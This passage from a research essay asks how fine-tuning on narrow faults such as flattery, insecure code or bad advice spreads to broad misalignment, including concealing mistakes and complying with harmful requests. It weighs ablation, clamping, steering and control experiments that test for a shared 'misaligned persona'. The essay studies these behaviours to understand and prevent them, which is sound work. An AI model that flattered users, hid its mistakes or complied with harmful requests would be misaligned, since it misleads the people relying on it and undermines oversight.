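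Li and colleagues go further and reject the idea of a general evil persona. When they prompted four models to be evil, the correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.08. But this average combines −0.66 in Olmo with +0.69 in Gemma, so it doesn't show that distance and misalignment are unrelated. It also seems possible that training and prompting raise the same variable, but in different conversations.

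The OpenAI study supports an explanation between one common cause and a separate cause for each behaviour. It selected the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment when steered. The activity of the "toxic persona" feature separated every misaligned copy from every aligned one. But steering that feature increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, while steering a feature related to sarcasm did produce factual errors. No single feature's effect matched the mixture of faults in any copy.

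*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and could bring misaligned copies back almost to normal. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight misaligned behaviours in eight models after training on 13 datasets, and found that copies with similar overall rates could have very different profiles. If training acted only through one common cause, the profiles from different datasets should pass the proportionality test. A few common causes, combined with effects specific to each dataset, seem more plausible.

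### Holding the candidate still during training

Similar directions show at most that training moved the same variable in several copies. To test whether the spread depends on that movement, researchers have to prevent the movement. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) did this by ablating chosen directions while training copies on insecure code, then testing the copies without the ablation. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that this method reduced misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. If neutral copies gave almost no misaligned answers, a tenfold reduction would mean that about 90% of the spread depended on the ablated directions.

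Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a softer constraint. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice and chose 20 features that training had changed and that could both cause and repair misalignment when steered. They then trained new copies with a penalty for moving these features in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

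where z is its activity in the copy and z₀ its activity in the original model on the same text. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the feature above its original level.

Without the penalty, 40% of the copies' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8%. These reductions would mean that 48% or 93% of the spread runs through the features, depending on the strength of the penalty. The very strong penalty also made 12% of the answers incoherent, but training only the layers up to the penalised one avoided most of the incoherence and still reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%.

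Penalising the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of training. At one setting, the penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains, while the copies gave the bad advice they were trained to give only about 4% less often. Penalising random features had a partial effect or none. This is good evidence that much of the spread depends on these features, but weaker evidence that they are a common cause, because copies could learn to give bad advice almost as well without them. The selection also favoured features that affect misalignment, although the final test used different questions.

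Nadaf ran the original model on identical answers after two prompts, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activation gave a small set of directions as the candidate cause, without using any misaligned copy. Removing these directions throughout training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

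But the copies also stopped giving the bad advice they were trained on (A). Their score for it fell from 0.902 to 0.000, so they hadn't learned A, and the absence of B is weak evidence about whether A can promote B directly. Nadaf points out that both scores came from the same judge's ratings of alignment, so anything that improved all the answers would lower both. Either a common cause or an intervention that prevents the model from imitating bad characters at all would produce this result.

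The timing of the intervention made a large difference. Removing the directions after a copy was already misaligned, rather than during its training, eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Either the finished copy also expresses misalignment through other mechanisms, or the removal was less effective at that stage. Both versions are worth running and reporting separately, because removal during training tests how the spread forms, while removal afterward tests what maintains it.

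### Why steering during training is not a clamp

Counterintuitively, Chen and colleagues prevented unwanted traits by adding each trait's persona vector during training and removing it before testing. Drake and Eberstadt tried the opposite, steering a model away from misalignment while training it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50% in three repeated experiments, while steering along random directions didn't raise them.

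These results are less contradictory than they seem, because training can compensate for a constant push. Suppose the candidate starts at 0 and the model fits the training data best when the candidate is at 5. If the team adds 5 throughout training, the weights don't need to change the candidate, and it returns to 0 when the steering stops. If the team subtracts 5, the weights have to raise the candidate by 10 to reach 5, so it ends at 10 in the test. A clamp fixes the candidate's value whatever the weights are, so changing the weights to counteract it doesn't improve the fit.

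Steering during training can also affect behaviours it was not meant to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models to hallucinate while adding the hallucination vector at different strengths. At the strongest setting, the copy of Qwen2.5-7B still scored 77.3% for hallucination, but the share of harmful requests it complied with fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance fell from 61% to 22%, although hallucination was still 94.6%.

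We could treat hallucination as A and harmful compliance as B. Most of B's rise then seems to depend on the vector, while A seems able to rise without it. The unsteered copies give this some support. The Llama copy trained on hallucination complied with 61% of harmful requests, and the one trained on sycophancy with only 8%. However, Tang and colleagues did not train any copies on neutral data with the steering on, so they can't rule out that the vector makes any model refuse more often, whether or not hallucination training has weakened its refusals. Each result also comes from a single training run.

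### Matching the copies

Even with all four groups, the clamp may slow the learning of A. Suppose the free copies flatter in 90% of conversations and hide mistakes in 30%, while the clamped copies flatter in 70% and hide mistakes in 4%. The team should compare the clamped copies with earlier checkpoints of the free copies that also flattered in 70%. If those checkpoints hid mistakes in 6% of conversations, the rise from the neutral rate of 2% is 4 points without the clamp and 2 points with it. The candidate then accounts for 50% of the rise, rather than the 93% calculated from the final copies.

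This is a realistic worry because misalignment can appear late. In the runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, the models had on average acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint was step 8 of 40. Two copies can therefore write insecure code almost equally well but differ greatly in misalignment. Ideally, the team would match copies on level of A and amount of training, and compare them throughout training rather than at one checkpoint.

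The delay is also some evidence against a simple direct link, because such a link should raise B as soon as A rises. But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and the internal change may come before the change in behaviour. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although measured misalignment was still zero. The team should therefore record the candidate's value at every checkpoint, as well as the behaviours.

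The training method can determine whether the candidate moves. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. The model moved towards the misaligned persona and gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. When they instead trained all the weights on the same data, the model moved slightly away from the persona and gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time. The clamped and free copies therefore need the same training method.

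### When training finds another route

A clamp holds one variable fixed, but training may produce the same result through others. Ustaomeroglu and Qu observed this when they trained for more than one pass through the data. Misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty on the 20 features.

The researchers first checked whether the layers above layer 20, where they had applied the penalty, had learned to work around it. Freezing those layers didn't stop misalignment from returning. But when they replaced layer 20's activations with the original model's as the copy wrote each word, the misalignment disappeared, so the signal for it was already present at that layer. They searched layer 20 again and found other features that could control misalignment. Penalising these along with the original features kept misalignment lower, though not at zero.

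In the four-group design, a detour like this would raise concealment in the clamped copies and make a direct link look more important than it is. The team can reduce the risk by estimating the share early in training, when B has just begun to rise in the free copies. If the share starts at 93% and falls steadily as training continues, a detour is a likely explanation, and the team should search the clamped copies for a new candidate.

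It's still unclear how hard it is to learn A alone. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, but no run stayed better aligned elsewhere without fitting the narrow training data less well. The penalised copies in *BLOCK-EM* came much closer to learning A alone. Narrow solutions therefore seem to exist, but ordinary training may seldom reach them because changing the shared variable is easier.

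### Training in the reverse order

As a further test, the team trains some copies on flattery and then concealment, and others in the reverse order. Suppose a fresh copy needs 400 examples before it hides mistakes in half of its conversations. If copies that have already learned to flatter need only 150, while copies first trained on neutral answers still need 400, then learning flattery has made concealment easier to learn. Learning concealment first should also make flattery easier to learn if both kinds of training strengthen a common cause, but not if the only link runs from flattery to concealment.

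A one-sided result doesn't exclude a common cause, because concealment training might change something specific to concealment without changing the shared variable. Measuring a third behaviour, such as overconfidence, can help. If concealment training raises overconfidence but leaves flattery unchanged, a single variable behind all three can't be the whole explanation, since raising it would have increased flattery too.

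Nadaf provides a small piece of evidence that the effect runs in both directions, using separate copies of a model rather than training one copy in sequence. The measure was how much more probability a model gave to misaligned answers than to aligned ones, on a logarithmic scale. Training on bad financial advice raised it by 51 units on medical questions, while training on bad medical advice raised it by 11 units on financial questions. We can't conclude much from the difference in size, because any training may shift answers to one set of questions more easily than answers to the other.

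### Repairing one behaviour

The team can also start with a copy that shows both flattery and concealment, and train away the flattery. If flattery affected concealment only while the copy was learning, concealment should remain. If flattery sustains concealment in the finished copy, or if the training weakens a common cause of both, concealment should fall too, so this test alone can't distinguish between the two.

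Repairing a copy with unrelated data is more informative. In the OpenAI study, 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of a copy trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and the same number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. After longer repair training, however, the copy repaired with health answers was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, even though its broad misalignment had almost gone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that writing insecure code sustains the misalignment, and it fits a shared variable that health training can lower.

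In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples also seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately, but most of the effect came from differences in answer length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and then aligned again repeatedly. A repair experiment therefore needs good and bad examples of equal length, and a comparison copy that receives the same amount of neutral training.

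The clamp can then show whether concealment fell because the repair lowered the candidate. Suppose the team trains the flattery out of a copy that hides mistakes in 30% of conversations, and concealment falls to 3%. The team repeats the repair with the candidate clamped at its raised value, matches the copies on flattery, and this time keeps the clamp on during the test. If concealment now falls only to 27%, then 24 points of the original 27-point drop, or 89%, depended on lowering the candidate. If it falls to 3% again, removing the flattery was enough, and the candidate wasn't sustaining the concealment.

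## Ruling out misleading results

Even a team that writes down the right predictions and measures every behaviour well can reach the wrong conclusion if the intervention has unintended effects. Most of these errors tend to favour either the common-cause account or the network account, so the team can start by checking for those that favour the account its result supports.

### Interventions that change too much

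In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argued that interventions in psychology are likely to be fat-handed and soft, and that researchers had no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from them. For example, a therapist might teach a depressed patient relaxation exercises to treat insomnia, and find that the patient also feels less worthless. Better sleep may have caused this, but the exercises may also have reduced that feeling directly.

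Eronen also argued that psychologists can realistically hold other causes fixed only for groups of people, and that group results may not apply to an individual. Researchers can avoid this problem in a language model by replaying one conversation with a single change, but the change may still affect more than they intended.

A fat-handed intervention, one that directly affects more than its target, can produce misleading evidence for either account. If a vector meant for flattery also acts directly on concealment, the team will see a link between the two behaviours that doesn't exist. A vector that acts on each behaviour separately can look like a common cause, even in the proportionality test.

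### Overlapping directions

Interventions inside a neural network are often fat-handed because of geometry. A space with 3,000 dimensions has room for only 3,000 directions at right angles to one another, and language models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, so some features must overlap.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, worked out how overlap between feature directions affects an intervention. Suppose each feature has a direction of length one, and the model reads a feature's value by measuring how far the activation lies along that direction. Adding δ to feature j then changes the model's reading of feature k by δ(fⱼ·fₖ), where fⱼ and fₖ are the two features' directions. If the directions for flattery and concealment have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 1 to flattery also raises the model's reading of concealment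 by 0.3.

This looks like a direct link, but two signs distinguish it from one. The change in concealment appears in the same layer that the team steers, before the model computes anything further. The effect is also symmetrical, so raising either flattery or concealment by 1 raises the other by 0.3.

As a control, the team can subtract the overlap from the steering vector. If f₁ is the flattery direction and f₂ the concealment direction, the vector (f₁ − 0.3f₂)/0.91 raises flattery by 1 and leaves concealment unchanged in that layer. If the model still conceals more mistakes, the overlap can't be the reason. However, if the two behaviours have a common cause, their directions may overlap because both contain it, and the subtraction would then remove it. If concealment doesn't increase with the corrected vector, that therefore counts against a direct link but not against a common cause.

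Miller and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap between features. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features and a penalty for overlap, inserted it halfway through the layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and adapted the rest of the model to it. In 30 maths problems about men, they swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another, in 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems was about the same.

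The evidence that side effects also decreased is weaker. The strongest penalty slightly increased the similarity between the altered answers and the originals, from 0.763 to 0.773 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but two milder penalties reduced it. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that a person's name has no bearing on the solution to a maths problem. Flattery and concealment are probably harder to separate than those two. The adapted model also differs from the original, so a team would have to check that the faults still cluster in it.

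### Self-repair

An ablation can also change a model's output too little, because later parts of the model may compensate for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer (a group of attention heads) with its output from other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and some late components that normally lower the score of the model's preferred word lowered it less. When they ablated a middle layer, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that score.

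Self-repair can hide a real common cause. In the earlier proportionality example, the loadings for flattery, concealment and overconfidence are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so an ablation that lowers the common cause by 0.5 should lower the three behaviours by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. If later layers restore 70% of the change in flattery but none of the other changes, flattery falls by only 0.12. Dividing each fall by its loading then gives 0.15, 0.50 and 0.50 instead of 0.50 for all three, and the team wrongly rejects a common cause.

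Later studies have found several sources of repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads while models processed ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes more than made up for the lost effect.

They attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalisation, a step that divides the activations by their overall size before the model chooses a word. Removing a component usually makes the activations smaller, so the division amplifies whatever is left. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's score of 10, and ablating it makes the remaining score grow by 2%, the new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The score drops by only 0.31, so the head seems to have contributed less than it did.

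*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the repair in one GPT-2 Small task to two heads that normally suppress the model's answer. When an ablation makes that answer less likely, these heads suppress it less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in the larger GPT-2 XL and attributed about half of the repair to increased contributions from remaining components.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the opposition was there from the start, so the model doesn't react to the ablation at all. They studied how four open models judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they would have had for the opposite statement, then measured the contributions of 81 units that come later in the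 computation.

For 68 of the 81 units, the contribution changed roughly linearly. Of these, 52 opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the contributions at the steps in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switched on only after the signal had disappeared would have produced a flat line and then a jump. The experiment covers a single task with one-word answers, and the researchers chose units associated with words for truth and falsity, so results may differ on other tasks.

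If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair is less of a problem for the proportionality test than it appears. Units that oppose a common cause in ordinary conversations already reduce the loadings a team estimates from those conversations, and they will reduce the effects of an intervention by the same factor as long as the candidate stays within its natural range.

Ablation often moves a candidate common cause outside its normal range. Suppose the candidate's activation averages 6 in conversations with faults and 4 in conversations without them. Setting it to 5 in both groups removes the difference between them, but ablation usually sets it to 0, far below either average. A better test sets it to several values between 4 and 6.

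Later layers can undo a clamp by rebuilding the candidate cause from other information. The correlations between the faults will then remain, and the team may wrongly conclude that something else produces them. The team should therefore measure the candidate in the layers after the clamp, and clamp it there too if it reappears.

### Patches that open a new route

An intervention on a single direction can change a model's output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that has three internal numbers. For an input x, these are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Changing h₁ never affects the output. Changing h₂ would, but it is always 0, so only h₃ carries the signal.

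Suppose we patch the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, copying its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The two runs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch splits that difference equally between h₁ and h₂. The three numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output as if the direction represented the input, but it acts through a route that the network never uses.

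Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The right answer is Mary. The researchers used Distributed Alignment Search to look among the neurons of layer 8 for a direction that represents which name came first. Earlier work had found that these neurons contribute little to this task.

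Patching the resulting direction closed 46.7% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Patching all of the layer's neurons at once closed none of it. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect later computation, the figure fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. By contrast, a direction in the main activations, which all later layers read, closed 140.7% of the gap and still closed 127.5% after the same correction. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

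This error favours the latent-cause account, because a search for a direction that changes five faults may find one that can change them but doesn't cause them to vary in ordinary conversations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for such routes, which are inactive on a model's natural activations but influence its behaviour once an intervention switches them on. Makelov and colleagues suggest that these pathways also explain why Hase's team could edit facts at layers that didn't seem to store them.

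Several developers of Distributed Alignment Search replied to the paper. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and regard the phenomenon as a fact about how networks represent information. They also calculate that the correction rejects h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. After the correction, patching h₃ from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

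That figure depends on leaving the corrected direction at its reduced length of 0.45. The patching formula requires a length of one, and rescaling the direction to that length gives an output of 5. h₃ then passes, but so does the halfway direction. The output depends on the three numbers only through 2h₂ + h₃, so copying that combination always copies the answer. The correction therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in the small network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the neurons affect later layers through up to 768 combinations.

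Wu and colleagues' stronger point is that the effect was small. Patching the layer 8 direction changed the name GPT-2 chose in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the main activations. They conclude that the search of layer 8 failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer, because several components may share the signal. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts, since such a direction may only return the desired answer.

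A team studying traits can avoid most of these problems by searching the main activations, fitting the candidate direction to many conversations and testing it on new ones. The team should also compare the effect of patching that direction with the effect of patching the whole layer. If patching the single direction has a much larger effect, it may have activated a route the model doesn't normally use, or disturbed two routes whose effects normally cancel out.

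### Damage that looks like a common cause

An intervention that damages the model can change many behaviours at once, which can look like evidence for the latent-cause account. A damaged model makes more errors, so it has more errors to leave unmentioned. If it stays as confident as before, it also becomes more overconfident. Two of the three faults would then increase even if they were otherwise unrelated.

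Comparing the effects of raising and lowering the candidate cause can help the team detect damage to the model, because damage usually makes performance worse in both cases. The team can also score concealment as the share of mistakes that the model fails to mention, which doesn't rise merely because the model makes more mistakes.

Another control is a disturbance of equal size that is unrelated to the candidate. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses this control in a vision model, changing activations at the same place and by the same amount as an ablation, but in a way unrelated to what the ablated block computed. How other blocks compensated for the ablation depended on what the ablated block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

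Ablations of equal size can do different amounts of damage, because models respond much more strongly to changes in some directions than in others. A team could instead compare ablations that lower an unrelated ability by the same amount. Suppose ablating the candidate direction lowers arithmetic accuracy from 90% to 80% and raises overconfidence by 10 points. If unrelated ablations that also lower arithmetic accuracy to 80% raise overconfidence by 9 points, at most about one point of the increase is specific to the candidate.

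### One network, several causal descriptions

Even after a perfectly clean intervention, more than one causal description can fit the same network. Makelov and colleagues point out that the roles of their three internal numbers depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the coordinates makes the halfway direction the one that carries the signal, without changing what the network computes. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing x as x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways.

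The same ambiguity affects the choice between a common cause and a direct link. Suppose one layer contains three independent numbers, s, e₁ and e₂, and later layers compute flattery as s + e₁ and concealment as s + e₂. We can describe that layer in at least three ways:

| Description | Variables | Flattery | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | s, e₁, e₂ | s + e₁ | s + e₂ |
| Separate variables | p = s + e₁, q = s + e₂ | p | q |
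| Direct link | p = s + e₁, d = e₂ − e₁ | p | p + d |

Raising s while holding e₁ and e₂ fixed raises both flattery and concealment. Raising p while holding q fixed raises only flattery. Raising p while holding d fixed raises concealment as much as flattery, as though flattery's own variable influenced concealment. All three descriptions are correct about every possible change to this layer, and the results differ only because different variables are held fixed.

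In ordinary conversations s, e₁ and e₂ vary independently, whereas p and d are correlated, which is some reason to prefer the common-cause description. But this isn't decisive. If the three numbers are normally distributed with equal variance, any rotation of them also gives independent numbers. Evidence from outside the layer helps more. The team could look for an earlier layer that has computed s but not yet e₁ or e₂, and clamp s there. The team could also force the model's text to contain flattery. If concealment doesn't change, the "direct link" is a relationship between internal variables, and flattery itself does not cause concealment.

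The choice becomes almost unlimited if researchers may use any method, however complicated, to translate activations into variables. Suppose every conversation produces a different activation at layer 20. A program could then identify the conversation from its activation and look up the value of any variable the researchers have invented. When they change that value, the program could supply the activation from another conversation that ends in the answer they predicted.

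Such an intervention would always succeed, as long as the invented causal model gets the normal answers right and every answer it predicts occurs at the end of some conversation. This success would show only that the translation was flexible, so it makes sense to restrict the translation, for example to a single direction or a few.

Researchers can test whether the restriction is tight enough by repeating the search on a scrambled version of the task. With Distributed Alignment Search, they could shuffle the values of approval-seeking among the conversations. If the new search finds a direction that seems to control the shuffled variable equally well on the same conversations, the original success is not evidence that the model represents approval-seeking. *Size-Matched Nulls* describes the equivalent test for probes, which compares a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on randomly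 assigned labels.

A team can therefore reasonably claim that one number, at a stated layer and under a stated kind of translation, predicted the effects of interventions better than the rival descriptions it tested, but not that it has found *the* latent variable behind a trait. The claim is much stronger if the predictions also hold for behaviours, conversations and kinds of intervention not used in the search. The choice of rivals also matters, because comparing one common cause with no structure at all does not test whether the behaviours form a network with direct links.

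### Trying the tests on networks with a known structure

Because these tests can go wrong in so many ways, the best check is to run them all on networks for which the right answer is known. One group would build small networks in which the correlations between behaviours come from a single shared variable, from direct links, or from both. A second group would run the tests without knowing which network is which, and record its conclusions before seeing the answers.

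Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, tested sparse autoencoders in a simpler setting. They trained small language models on three artificial languages, including nested brackets and arithmetic expressions, until over 99% of the models' output was grammatical. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and found features that matched variables in the grammar. One feature was active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence.

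Clamping this feature to its maximum, to zero, or to the negative of its maximum made no difference. In the reported examples, a sequence that needed four more expressions still received four, and one that needed eight still received eight. Clamping a feature that was active only on adjectives also had essentially no effect. The model must keep track of the expressions somehow, since it nearly always writes the right number. A team that chose this feature as its candidate would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model has no variable that tracks them.

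Menon and colleagues did not test whether researchers can tell a shared variable from direct links. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this, although the experiment would require fairly few resources.

The main difficulty is making sure each network has the intended structure. Training one network on text with a common cause and another on text with direct links isn't enough, because the two kinds of text can have exactly the same probabilities, so a network trained on either could learn either mechanism. The builders should put the structure into the network itself. For a common cause, three separate modules could each produce one fault, all using the same number from a shared module. For direct links, each module would have its own random input and pass its result to the next.

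The builders should tune all the networks to give the same correlations, so that the testers have to rely on interventions. They should also rotate the activations at random and undo the rotation in the next step. This leaves the behaviour unchanged but prevents the testers from finding the shared number by inspecting single neurons. Before handing the networks over, the builders should cut each planted connection and confirm that the correlation it produces disappears. Some networks should contain features that could mislead the testers, such as overlapping directions, a backup module or an unused route.

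Suppose the builders make 100 networks of each kind and the testers give these verdicts (the numbers are invented):

| Planted structure | "Common cause" | "Direct links" | "Both" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 88 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Direct links | 6 | 80 | 8 | 6 |
| Both | 31 | 12 | 47 | 10 |

The tests look accurate for the two pure structures, but they miss more than half of the mixtures. Of the 125 networks that the testers attributed to a common cause alone, only 88 (70%) had that structure. If mixtures are twice as common in real models as either pure structure, that share falls to 56%. A team should therefore report the full table, not just overall accuracy.

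Testing more networks also gives a tighter limit on the testers' true error rate. If they make no errors on 100 networks of one kind, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 20 networks, it could be as high as 14%.

Real language models are larger and messier than any planted network, so the error rates for real traits are probably higher. To make the test more realistic, the builders could add the same structures to copies of an existing chat model, using a small number of extra weights, and ask the testers to find them among everything else the model has learned.
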